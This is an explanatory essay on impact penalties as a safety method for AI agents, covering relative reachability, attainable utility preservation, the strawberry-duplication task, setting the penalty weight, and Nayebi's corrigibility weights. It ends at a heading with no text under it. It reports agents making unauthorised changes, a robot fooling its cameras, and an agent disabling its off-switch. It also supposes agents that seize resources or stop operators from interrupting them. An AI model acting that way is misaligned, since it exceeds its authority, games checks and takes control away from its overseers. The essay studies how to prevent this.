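# Whether impact regularization can keep highly capable agents safe

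## What an impact penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

Impact regularization is a proposed safety method for AI agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers score the agent on how well it does a task, then subtract a penalty for how much it changes the rest of the world. Researchers developed the idea mainly between 2015 and 2021, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. They wanted an agent that would do little harm even if its designers had specified the wrong goal.

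### What a stated goal leaves out

Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a robot with no other reward will probably knock the vase over. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything. An objective that covers only part of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may wreck the rest for a tiny gain on the task.

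This problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. A weak AI told to filter spam will sort messages more or less as its owner intended, because it can't do much else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observed that an AI could also filter spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy cancer cells by killing the patient. Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained the general reason. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in the world, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this for a world with limited resources, where everything the objective omits ends up at its minimum if the optimisation settles.

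Present-day agents already show the problem on a small scale. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) gave frontier coding agents 150 harmless-looking tasks, each with a hidden test for one kind of damage. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. In one task, the user wanted a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text again on a second run. One agent did this by emptying the source file. Chen and colleagues picked tasks on which weaker agents had already caused the damage, so the 37% doesn't estimate how often agents complete ordinary work without harm.

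Tao Tan, Yue Sun and colleagues found a lower rate in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. The rate was 4.1% for requests with only one sensible reading. None of these agents had an impact penalty, so the study measures how often the problem occurs but doesn't test whether a penalty would prevent it.

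One remedy is to penalise the specific harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did one another favours, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on the damaging favours cut the rate of harm in those cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also made the agents somewhat less helpful. Writing that penalty required knowing about the absent team, whereas impact regularization is meant to prevent harms nobody has anticipated.

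### The general form

An impact penalty puts a price on change as such. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, wrote down a form that covers most of the proposals:

score = task reward − λ × distance(actual state, baseline state)

Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier written U = u − μR, where u represents the task, R is the penalty, and μ weights the penalty, as λ does. The formula leaves many choices open about the baseline, the distance, the predictions the agent uses to compute both, and λ.

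**The baseline** is the state of the world with which the designers compare the agent's effects. The world's starting state is a bad baseline, though an obvious one, because the world also changes without the agent's help. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show this with a toy sushi restaurant in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. With the starting state as the baseline and a sensible measure of distance, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the dish would be gone once the customer ate it, and that would count as a change from the starting state.

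Most proposals therefore compare the actual world with one in which the agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never switched on. This fixes the sushi problem but creates another. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent rescues it. The agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the do-nothing world. Later work mostly avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that same moment, so the agent is penalized for a change only once and has no reason to undo it.

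Even then, doing nothing is not always harmless. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent compared with that baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The agent should also sometimes undo what it did. For example, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field still needed a baseline that permits this kind of undoing but rules out the kind in the vase example.

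**The impact measure** is the rule that turns the difference between the two worlds into a number. It can't count every physical difference, because any action permanently changes how atoms are arranged. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by millions or billions of varied, fairly coarse quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no AI could seize much power without disturbing some of them. The measured impact depends on how the designers represent the world. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which can be represented as either an unchanging object or a constantly changing one.

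The agent's predictions don't appear in the penalty formula, but the agent has to estimate the two worlds that the formula compares from its own model of how things work. Naiff and Goel (2023) treated this as a separate problem in *Low-impact agency* and found little written about it. An effect that the agent doesn't foresee adds nothing to the penalty. An agent that foresees a great deal has the opposite problem, because it can predict that merely moving about will change next month's weather. Lindner and colleagues expected such an agent either to do nothing or, if the penalty had a lower weight, to be restrained too little from causing the effects that matter.

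**The penalty weight**, λ, sets how much the agent's impact counts against the task. At zero the agent ignores its impact, and at a high enough value it does nothing. In between, λ is meant to separate the changes a task needs from the ones it doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues compared an agent that breaks a vase to save a few steps with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but the omelette is worth much more than the saved steps, so a suitable λ stops the agent from breaking the vase and still lets it break the eggs. Finding such a λ for a powerful agent is a separate difficulty.

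### Two measures

Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed *relative reachability*. Write R(x → y) for how well the agent could get from state x to state y: it is 0 if the agent can't get there at all, and in the usual version it is lower the longer the trip takes. With s for the actual state, b for the baseline state and N for the number of possible states, the measure is

relative reachability penalty = (1/N) × Σ max( R(b → x) − R(s → x), 0 ), summed over all states x

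The penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach the states it could have reached from the baseline. For example, imagine a world of ten states, all of which the agent could still reach if it did nothing. If smashing a vase puts the four states with an intact vase out of reach, the penalty is 0.4, ignoring travel time.

Relative reachability averages over possible states so that the penalty grows as more of them become unreachable. An older kind of measure looked only at whether the agent could return to the baseline state, and it gave the maximum penalty to any irreversible act. An agent that had broken one vase could then break ninety-nine more without any further penalty.

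*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) looks at goals where relative reachability looks at states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each of these the agent learns Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward for that goal that the agent could still collect if it took the action now and afterwards pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for action a in state s is

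AUP penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), both summed over the auxiliary goals i

The penalty is how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, as a share of the ability it would have if it did nothing. Suppose there are two such goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action would raise one to 12 and lower the other to 7. The changes of 2 and 3 add up to 5, the total under inaction is 20, and the penalty is 0.25 before the weight is applied.

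Taking the absolute value of the difference means that the penalty counts gains as well as losses, which is the main difference from relative reachability. Turner and colleagues had in mind an agent that is about to be shut down. Disabling the off-switch would make it more able to achieve nearly everything, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want, and Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random. They reasoned that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to change together. Spilled paint on a factory floor, for example, gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers should have written down. In their experiments, as few as five random goals were enough. This surprising result is the best argument that a measure of impact might not need to contain a description of human values.

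### The hope and the tests

Impact penalties rest on the hope that "change little" has a simpler core than "do nothing bad." What counts as bad depends on the details of everything people care about, and Armstrong and Levinstein noted that the list of prohibitions has to grow with the AI's power, from killing people to imprisoning them to making them less free or less happy. If "change little" is simpler, designers might write it down once, or an agent might learn it from a manageable number of examples. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that many otherwise unsafe goals would then become safe, even for a very powerful AI. One much-discussed test case is an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and do nothing else.

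Several arguments make it plausible that low impact is easier to specify than human values, though they don't provide a specification. Amodei and colleagues noted that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but should both avoid knocking over the furniture, so a penalty learned on one job might carry over to another. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Naiff and Goel added that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good would still agree that it is a big change, and that a measure that overstates impact mostly just makes the agent less useful.

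The early tests took place in gridworlds, simulated rooms a few squares across in which the agent can step in four directions or wait. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five of them. Its main version got the best possible outcome in all five, while an ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in three. The main version planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its environment, and a version without such a model disabled the off-switch in one of the five. Krakovna and colleagues said that computing relative reachability exactly was not tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. Later work applied AUP in more complex environments, and Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used a penalty modelled on AUP to restrain language-model agents.

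Success in a gridworld is evidence that a penalty can produce the right incentives when the agent has few choices and the experimenters know beforehand which side effect to look for. It is weak evidence about an agent that can think of plans its designers can't, because an agent with only five possible moves has little opportunity to find a clever way around the penalty. Naiff and Goel still listed whether these approaches fail with a capable enough agent as an open problem.

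That problem is easier to think about in parts, because a penalty could fail in quite different ways:

- Is the measure right? It should give high numbers to the changes people would mind and low numbers to the ones they wouldn't, including in situations nobody tested.
- Can a strong optimiser comply in letter only? Even a measure that looks right on every plan its designers can think of may give a low number to some harmful plan that they can't, and the agent has a reason to search for such plans whenever they score better on the task.
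- Would a trained agent care about the penalty at all? The formula describes an agent that maximises the score. Designers who subtract a penalty during training get whatever agent the training produces, and it may have learned to keep its impact low only where that paid.

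## Duplicating a strawberry: a bounded task for a low-impact agent

The two-strawberry task comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on keeping very capable AI under control. He stated it in a conversation with the author Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (February 2018): "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." He then restated the task as putting the strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe. In 2022, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, described a stricter version in which the AI puts the strawberries on the plate and then does nothing else.

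Yudkowsky deliberately picked a task that raises no deep moral question. He still thought it involved at least 90% of the work of aligning an AI, which means getting it to do what its designers intend.

### What the task tests

Soares explained the task as a test of power, steerability and stopping.

**Power.** Nobody today can copy a strawberry cell by cell. The AI would have to invent its own biotechnology, which Yudkowsky expected to be sophisticated but clearly physically possible. This requirement keeps the test from being too easy, since an agent that can't do much has a low impact whatever its designers do. Some readers of Soares's essay doubted that the task needs a generally intelligent AI. They thought specialised tools might be enough, because the work breaks down into many moderately hard engineering problems, a lot of them specific to strawberries. If they are right, passing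 the test would be weaker evidence about highly capable agents than Yudkowsky and Soares supposed.

**Steerability.** The AI has to copy strawberries, not do something else that looked the same during training. Yudkowsky (2016) treated this problem separately from side effects in *Goal-concept identification*, which discusses how to ask an AI for a strawberry without getting a plastic one.

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, from the online encyclopedia Arbital, shows how the request can go wrong. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) One person holds strawberries and other objects up to the AI's camera, and a second person presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The AI could learn the concept "strawberry", or it could learn "whatever makes that person press the button". Both fit the training examples perfectly,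 but an AI with the second concept might try to manipulate the person at the button.

A commenter on the entry recalled hearing about a real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Giving the robot the positions of its own joints fixed the problem.

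An impact penalty doesn't help with steering. It can only make a badly steered agent less harmful.

An impact penalty is meant to handle the stopping part of the task. Yudkowsky listed some convenient ways for the AI to get the strawberries made: it could build other superintelligences to help, prevent anyone from shutting it down, or put giant fortresses around the plate. Soares thought an AI that did none of this would have to either be corrigible (let people correct it or switch it off) or share a delicate human sense of what counts as doing nothing.

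### The overfilled cauldron

Getting an agent to stop can be difficult even when its task is finite, like duplicating a strawberry. Arbital describes tasks of this kind as ones an AI can finish once and for all, in a limited space and time and with limited effort. In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 MIRI talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky explained the difficulty with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring in water until the cauldron overflows.

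Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom gets no extra points for extra water, so the goal looks modest. But the broom can't be certain how things will turn out, so it picks the action with the highest expected score:

expected score = P(full) × 1 + P(not full) × 0 = P(full)

The broom's goal has become making a full cauldron as probable as possible, which has no natural end because the probability never quite reaches 1. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, imagined a broom that is already 99.9% sure of success, but the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. As long as the broom has resources to spare, adding another bucket of water helps a little and has no downside for the broom. Building more brooms also helps, in case something happens to the first one.

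Mickey would much rather accept a 0.1% chance of an unfilled cauldron than a flooded workshop, but he left flooding out of the broom's score. Yudkowsky noted that this omission would do little harm if the broom could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty. It becomes harmful when the broom can think of more things to do, as with the AI that filters spam.

### Four plans for two strawberries

An impact penalty is meant to give the agent a reason to stop. For example, a hypothetical agent might have four plans for making the strawberries. Each plan's score is its chance of success minus λ times its measured impact. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

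| Plan | Chance of success | Measured impact | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bench work | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Automated laboratory | 0.90 | 3 | **0.90** | **0.87** |
| Seize the world's resources | 0.999 | 1000 | **0.999** | −9.001 |

Without a penalty, seizing the world's resources scores highest, because its chance of success is 0.099 above the laboratory's. At λ = 0.01, the laboratory scores highest, because seizing everything adds 997 units of impact and therefore a penalty of 9.97, far more than the 0.099 it gains. The laboratory still scores higher than bench work because it adds 0.30 to the chance of success and only 0.02 to the penalty. Other values of λ can favour other plans, so choosing λ is a problem in its own right.

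The laboratory plan scores highest only because the measure assigned an impact of 1000 to seizing the world's resources. If the agent found a way to seize them with a measured impact of 5, that plan would score 0.949 and would again be the highest.

Telling the agent that 90% is good enough would be simpler but doesn't work by itself, because the laboratory and the seizure both reach 90%, and the agent still has no reason to prefer the laboratory. Arbital similarly points out that a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold, might accept a plan to rewrite itself as a maximiser, since that plan also clears the threshold.

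Even with a penalty, the agent in the table still searches as hard as it can for the highest score, and part of that search now goes into pushing measured impact towards zero. Arbital's entry warns that this could cause problems of its own. It distinguishes low impact from *mild optimization*, in which the agent does the job fairly well with a fairly small footprint and then stops looking for improvements, and it lists mild optimization as an open problem. The strawberry task probably calls for both a penalty, which changes which plan is best, and some mild optimization, which would change how hard the agent looks for that plan.

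### What "nothing else" can mean

An agent cannot literally "do nothing else", because every action moves some atoms. Yudkowsky pointed out in MIRI's transcript that when he moves his hand, its gravity pulls very slightly on the Moon.

The task itself also requires changes to the world. The atoms in the strawberries have to come from somewhere, the computers use electricity, and new biotechnology needs equipment and experiments. A defender of the task suggested a more sensible reading. People put whatever the AI needs into a room, or a football stadium if a room is too small. The AI does the job there without a large direct effect on the world outside, and without deliberately steering the world towards a new large-scale state. On this reading, neither the Moon nor the electricity bill matters, but the fortress and the extra superintelligences are still ruled out.

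Arbital's entry illustrates the same idea with the word "just" in "just paint all cars pink". The AI shouldn't paint everything in sight to be sure of getting every car. It shouldn't build a second AI that does the painting and then fills the galaxy with pink cars, or tamper with people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour. It also shouldn't take control of more resources than the job needs, and it should ask before it develops new technology. Most of these limits also apply to the strawberry task, although an AI that has to invent a new biotechnology would need to ask often.

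These examples explain the idea well enough for a person, but they don't amount to a formula. "Large-scale" has no agreed unit, and whether an effect is deliberate depends on the agent's reasons, which a comparison of two worlds doesn't include. A formula would also have to specify which consequences of success to allow. News of the new biotechnology could change the world a great deal even if the AI never left its stadium, and deciding whether to count that change as impact may require some account of what people value.

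"Nothing else" also needs a time limit. If the score depends on the strawberries still being on the plate next year, then guarding the plate is part of the task, and the agent again has a reason to build the fortress. The designers can avoid this by scoring the plate at one fixed moment, but until then the agent still has the same reason as the broom to make extra sure.

### Plans that people can stop halfway

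A plan that has a low impact when completed can have a high impact if someone interrupts it. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposed that an agent should choose plans that people can readily redirect midway so that the net effect is very small.

His example is an AI that paints a car pink by building nanomachines, microscopic robots that make copies of themselves. Pressing an ordinary off-switch stops the AI but may leave the nanomachines running. If the plan is abortable, the AI has built every machine, including the copies, so that they all quietly self-destruct when someone gives the abort instruction. Written as a condition, a plan is abortable if, at every moment t before it ends,

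impact(the plan up to t, followed by the abort procedure) ≤ a small limit

The abort procedure may involve some work, because simply stopping can do harm, as it does for the driver on the winding road.

The ordinary impact penalty doesn't guarantee that a plan can be aborted safely. Suppose the automated laboratory grows engineered cells that would spread if its containment system lost power. The agent expects to finish the strawberries and destroy the cells, so the plan's measured impact is small. The cells could still escape if the power failed or a worried operator interrupted the work, but this risk adds to the expected impact only in proportion to the probability the agent assigns it. The penalty would also give the agent a reason to stop the operator from interfering, because an interruption would raise its impact. An abortable version of the plan would include a way to kill the cells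 at any stage, even with the agent switched off.

Abortability still requires a good impact measure, since its definition uses one. It also depends on someone noticing in time that the plan has gone wrong. But it constrains the unfinished plan as well as the final result, which matters more for a long biotechnology project than for a vase in a gridworld.

### Is it a good test?

Several commenters on Soares's essay found the strawberry task unnatural. One complaint was that nobody actually wants two identical strawberries, and that a better test would be Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot enters a home it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. People could easily check whether anything outside the home had changed. A defender of the strawberry task replied that making coffee is too easy. People understand every step and could even steer the robot by remote control,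 so they would learn little from the test about an AI whose methods its overseers can't follow. This seems right for highly capable agents, though the coffee test would still be a useful first test.

A more serious objection is that an AI with good values would fail the test. Almost two people die every second, and an AI that cared about them would be unlikely to do nothing after duplicating the strawberry. So an AI can be good without passing the test, and the critic who raised this objection suspected that passing might be harder than achieving the alignment people need to survive.

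Reading "nothing else" as "don't steer the large-scale state of the world" answers the complaint about moving atoms, but the benevolent AI would still fail the task, because saving lives all over the planet is that kind of steering. This is the right requirement for a test of impact penalties. Designers add a penalty because they don't trust the objective they have written. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of how to help people would also rate its own interventions as improvements, and the penalty is supposed to hold it back anyway.

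The two sides also disagree about which kind of alignment is harder. Defenders of the task think getting an AI to copy a strawberry safely is vastly easier than getting it to act on everything people value, because the designers need to convey far less about human values. They concede that such an AI would be more brittle and would depend on people choosing its tasks carefully. They care about the task mainly because they think an AI powerful and restrained enough to do it could help prevent a catastrophe.

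The critic's other argument was about how agents acquire goals. The critic held that training builds habits of pursuing certain outcomes, and that those habits persist after one success. An AI that had learned to breed one puppy would probably go on to breed another, and would look after itself so that it could. Likewise, the critic argued, it would be very hard to raise a child whose main aim in life was to copy a single strawberry, and harder still to raise one with no other aims. The agent in the table doesn't have this problem because it is assumed to maximise its score. For an agent that gets its aims from training, a correct formula for "nothing else" might not be enough.

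## How strong the penalty has to be

Even if the designers have an impact measure that gives every harmful plan a high number and every acceptable plan a low one, they still have to choose λ.

### From inaction to seizing everything

The best of the four strawberry plans depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty weight λ | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Do nothing |
| 0.15 to 0.6 | Bench work |
| About 0.0001 to 0.15 | Automated laboratory |
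| Below about 0.0001 | Seize the world's resources |

At each threshold, two neighbouring plans tie:

threshold λ = extra task score ÷ extra impact

Going from bench work to the laboratory adds 0.30 to the chance of success and 2 to the impact, so the threshold is 0.15. Going from the laboratory to seizing everything adds 0.099 to the chance of success and 997 to the impact, so the threshold is about 0.0001.

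The agent has to compare each plan with its best alternative, which may not be doing nothing. At λ = 0.2 the laboratory scores 0.30, which beats doing nothing, but bench work scores 0.40. TurnTrout (2020), the pen name of Alex Turner, lead author on the AUP paper, explained this with odd jobs in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but compared with mowing the lawn, it pays only $25 more for three extra hours, or about $8.33 an hour. A person who values an hour at $10 should therefore choose the lawn over the route.

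In the strawberry example, the designers don't need to set λ precisely. The laboratory is the best plan across a range of values, the highest about 1,500 times the lowest. But the range is this wide only because the task score can't exceed 1 and the agent has only four plans.

### What moves the thresholds

Suppose the score is the expected number of strawberry pairs, and an agent with the world's resources could make a million of them. Seizing everything then scores higher than doing nothing whenever λ is below 1,000. Building the laboratory beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.3, and at those values seizing everything scores far higher than either. So as λ falls, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to seizing everything, and no value of λ makes it build the laboratory.

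In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson gave a more extreme case, a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. TurnTrout replied that utility in this setting lies between 0 and 1. This limit solves the problem, because any plan with an impact above 1/λ then scores less than doing nothing, however well it does the task. At λ = 0.01, for example, the agent will never choose a plan with an impact above 100.

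Dividing the number of strawberry pairs by a million would also keep the score below 1, but it wouldn't help, because it would shrink the laboratory's score by the same factor. The score has to stop rising once people have what they asked for. This is easy to arrange for two strawberries but harder for a goal like profit, where the designers would have to decide how much is enough.

Hobson preferred a fixed limit on impact to a penalty. With a limit, the agent picks the highest-scoring plan whose impact is within it, and a higher reward can't raise the limit. With the original four plans, the agent builds the laboratory under any limit from 3 up to just under 1,000, about a 333-fold range, compared with a 1,500-fold range under a penalty. The penalty does better here because seizing everything adds so little to the chance of success. Under a fixed limit, the agent would take even that small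 gain if the limit allowed it. TurnTrout favoured penalties partly because they tend to leave more room before a catastrophe becomes the best plan. That advantage depends on the bounded score, so a fixed limit would be safer for designers who can't bound theirs.

A more capable agent also has more plans to choose from. Suppose the designers have tested λ = 0.01 and watched the agent build one laboratory. A later version works out how to commandeer every laboratory in the city, which would raise its chance of success to 0.99 and its impact to 10. The new plan scores 0.89 and the single laboratory scores 0.87, so the agent chooses the new plan even though nobody has changed λ or the impact measure. To prevent this, the designers would have to raise λ to about 0.013.

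Greater ability can also make λ easier to set. If the agent instead finds a bench method that works 98% of the time with an impact of 1, seizing the world adds only 0.019 to its chance of success. Seizing the world would then be the best plan only if λ were below about 0.00002. The designers can't know which kind of plan a stronger agent will find, so a λ's success with a weaker agent is weak evidence that it will work for a stronger one.

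### Turner's theorems

TurnTrout proved that much the same pattern holds for any finite list of plans. His formulas use R, which equals 1/λ, so a larger R means a looser penalty. In terms of λ, the main results are:

- **A strict enough penalty produces inaction.** Above some λ, the agent picks whichever plan has the least impact. If doing nothing is the only plan with no impact, the agent does nothing.
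- **A weak enough penalty produces an ordinary maximiser.** Below some λ, the agent picks a plan with the highest possible task score, just as it would with no penalty.
- **Loosening never reduces impact.** As λ falls, each new best plan has a higher task score and a higher impact than the one before, and the agent never returns to a plan it has left behind.

The first result holds because task scores differ by a limited amount, so a large enough λ makes the penalty for any extra impact larger than the task score it could add. The second holds because a small enough λ makes the penalty smaller than the gap between the best task score and the next best. An impact penalty therefore doesn't make an agent safe at every value of λ, even if it measures impact perfectly.

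A further theorem lets designers choose λ without listing every plan. They need four numbers: the highest impact of any reasonable plan, the lowest impact of any catastrophe, and the task scores of the best and worst reasonable plans. If bench work and the laboratory are the reasonable plans, these numbers are 3, 1,000, 0.90 and 0.60. The theorem then gives a starting value:

λ = (best reasonable score − worst reasonable score) ÷ highest reasonable impact = 0.30 ÷ 3 = 0.1

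At this setting, the laboratory incurs a penalty of 0.3, which leaves it with a score of 0.6. No plan with a task score below 0.6 can beat that. A catastrophe incurs a penalty of at least 100 and can score at most 1 on the task. The theorem also guarantees that no catastrophe is the best plan unless λ falls below about 0.0004, roughly 250 times lower than the current setting.

This safety margin depends mostly on how much more impact a catastrophe has than a reasonable plan. In one of TurnTrout's examples, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the reasonable plans score between 0.4 and 0.7. λ can then fall to between a quarter and a fifth of its starting value before a catastrophe could become the best plan. If catastrophes had only twice the impact of reasonable plans, the theorem would give no guarantee.

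The ratio is likely to be smaller for ambitious tasks, because even a good way of doing them changes a lot. Copying a strawberry might take one laboratory, but wiping out a disease takes factories and clinics in most countries. Designers also have to estimate the ratio before they have seen what the agent can do. TurnTrout acknowledged that designers would still be reasoning informally about the ratio, but thought they would at least be reasoning about the right quantity.

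### Starting strict and loosening slowly

TurnTrout proposed setting λ by starting with a very strict penalty and loosening it slowly until the agent does something useful. With the four strawberry plans, the designers might start at λ = 0.8, where the agent does nothing, and halve λ repeatedly. They'd get bench work at 0.4 and 0.2 and the laboratory at 0.1. If they kept going, the agent would seize the world's resources after ten more halvings. If they instead divided 0.8 by 10,000 in a single step, the agent would go from doing nothing to seizing the world's resources, skipping both useful plans.

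A team that has proved it has a comfortable safety margin may still not know a safe value of R to start from. In a puzzle TurnTrout set for readers, such a team plans to begin at R = 1. The margin is relative, though, and nobody has shown that 1 is safe in the measure's units. He suggested starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. At the first setting, even a perfect task score would be worth no more than the impact of making one paperclip.

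The procedure also assumes that the agent's options stay the same between steps. If the agent learns something new after the test at 0.2, that test may be a poor guide to its behaviour at 0.1. People also have to recognise a good result so that they stop. A developer competing with others has a further reason to try one more step.

As designers lower λ, the agent's behavior may give no warning before it becomes unsafe. At λ = 0.0001, building the laboratory scores 0.8997 and seizing everything scores 0.8990. The agent still builds the laboratory exactly as it did at 0.1, because it carries out only the highest-scoring plan. At a slightly lower λ, seizing everything scores higher. Designers who lower λ too little lose some time and can try again, but if they lower it too much, the agent may already control the resources they would need to stop it, and then they can't go back to the previous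 setting.

### Whether a useful setting exists

Lowering λ to find the right setting makes sense only if some setting lets the agent be useful without allowing a catastrophe. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted in 2019 that such a setting would exist. He thought it was hard for an impact measure to avoid depending on human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still leave the agent able to do useful things. Most proposals were designed for the first two goals and barely addressed usefulness.

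In Shah's simplest example, the best possible score on a task is 1 and the penalty for doing anything at all is 2, so the agent always does nothing. This penalty is perfectly safe, and it met nearly all of Turner's requirements for impact measures, because none of them required that the agent be able to do its task.

A better measure could fail in the same way if useful plans change the world as much as harmful ones. Suppose a useful medical project has a 0.90 chance of success and an impact of 50, while a reckless version has a 0.95 chance and an impact of 40. The reckless version scores higher at every λ, so the agent will either choose it or do nothing, but will never choose the useful project. The assumption of a correct measure rules this case out, but Shah doubted that a measure without human values could be correct in this sense. He weakly predicted that AUP would either prevent an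 agent from designing a robot to care for the elderly or permit some catastrophe.

Turner replied that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. He warned against confusing "it can't be done" with "I don't presently see how to do it". Shah agreed that he hadn't proved his claim, but wanted anyone making a new proposal to explain why it avoided the problem. Turner later wrote that his own list of requirements should no longer guide the research and that Shah's three were about right.

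Victoria Krakovna, who led the relative reachability paper, suggested a direct test. The agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do it while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first behaviour at some value of λ, while a bad one would only switch between the other two as λ changes. This is a better test than checking that a strict penalty prevents the takeover, because a strict enough penalty always will.

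### Ranking caution above the task

Another approach is to put caution above the task, so that no task reward can outweigh it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gave an agent five separate scores in a fixed order of priority:

1. deference, which means waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. low impact, using a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole world
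5. usefulness at the task

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five. Nayebi makes the weights far enough apart that the sum works like a ranking. Write w₁ to w₅ for the weights, from largest to smallest, and B for the largest possible size of the task score, positive or negative. The conditions are

w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅

w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅

w₄ > (2B ÷ c) × w₅

Here c is the smallest amount of impact, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which the penalty must always outweigh any gain in task score. The last condition plays the role of λ. The task score can rise by at most 2B, from −B to B, and the condition makes the penalty for even the smallest counted impact larger than that. The task score needs a limit because no finite weight would be enough if B were infinite.

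Nayebi proved the main theorem for a one-round game in which the assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If the weights meet the conditions and the assistant chooses perfectly, it always waits, leaves the off-switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero. It does the task as well as it can within those limits. A separate result, that people benefit on average, also requires the person to switch the assistant off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown.

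In the strawberry example, the smallest impact above zero is 1 and the task score is at most 1, so the third condition requires a λ above 2. The agent already does nothing when λ is above 0.6, so this condition on its own would make it inactive. Nayebi's assistant can still be useful because it can wait for approval, and waiting has no impact. The person then has to make the hard decision about whether a plan's benefits justify its impact. That's safer than relying on λ, but the person must be able to judge the plan, which gets harder as the agent becomes more capable.

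The designers could apply the same inequality only to impacts of 1,000 or more. λ would then have to be above 0.002, and values just above that still favour the laboratory. But the designers would lose Nayebi's guarantee of zero impact and would again need to know how much impact the smallest catastrophe has.

Nayebi extended the result to tasks with many rounds and to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly. The theorem limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The limit is zero when there are no errors in learning or planning, and it rises in proportion to the errors. But the error in the learned scores has to be small in every situation, not just on average. This is a demanding condition for a capable agent, which may find the rare situations where its learned scores are wrong.

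The conditions also rule out long-term planning. They require each safety margin between the weights to exceed 2Wγ ÷ (1 − γ), where W is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + Bw₅ and γ is how much the next round counts compared with the present one. The margin for caution is smaller than w₄, while W is larger than 4w₄, so the inequality can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that values the next round so little would have little reason to start a long biotechnology project. The theorem is therefore little help with the strawberry task, although a better proof might relax this condition.

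Nayebi admits several other limits. Designers have to set the gaps between the weights by hand, and these stay fixed even when the agent becomes less certain about the world. The signals for honesty and impact work for chat-length interactions, but agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data. The impact score also needs more work before it can handle open-ended actions such as writing code or controlling a robot.

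Nayebi also proved that no procedure can determine, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules. Such a procedure could determine whether any given computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. We can still check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### Adjusting λ after each loss

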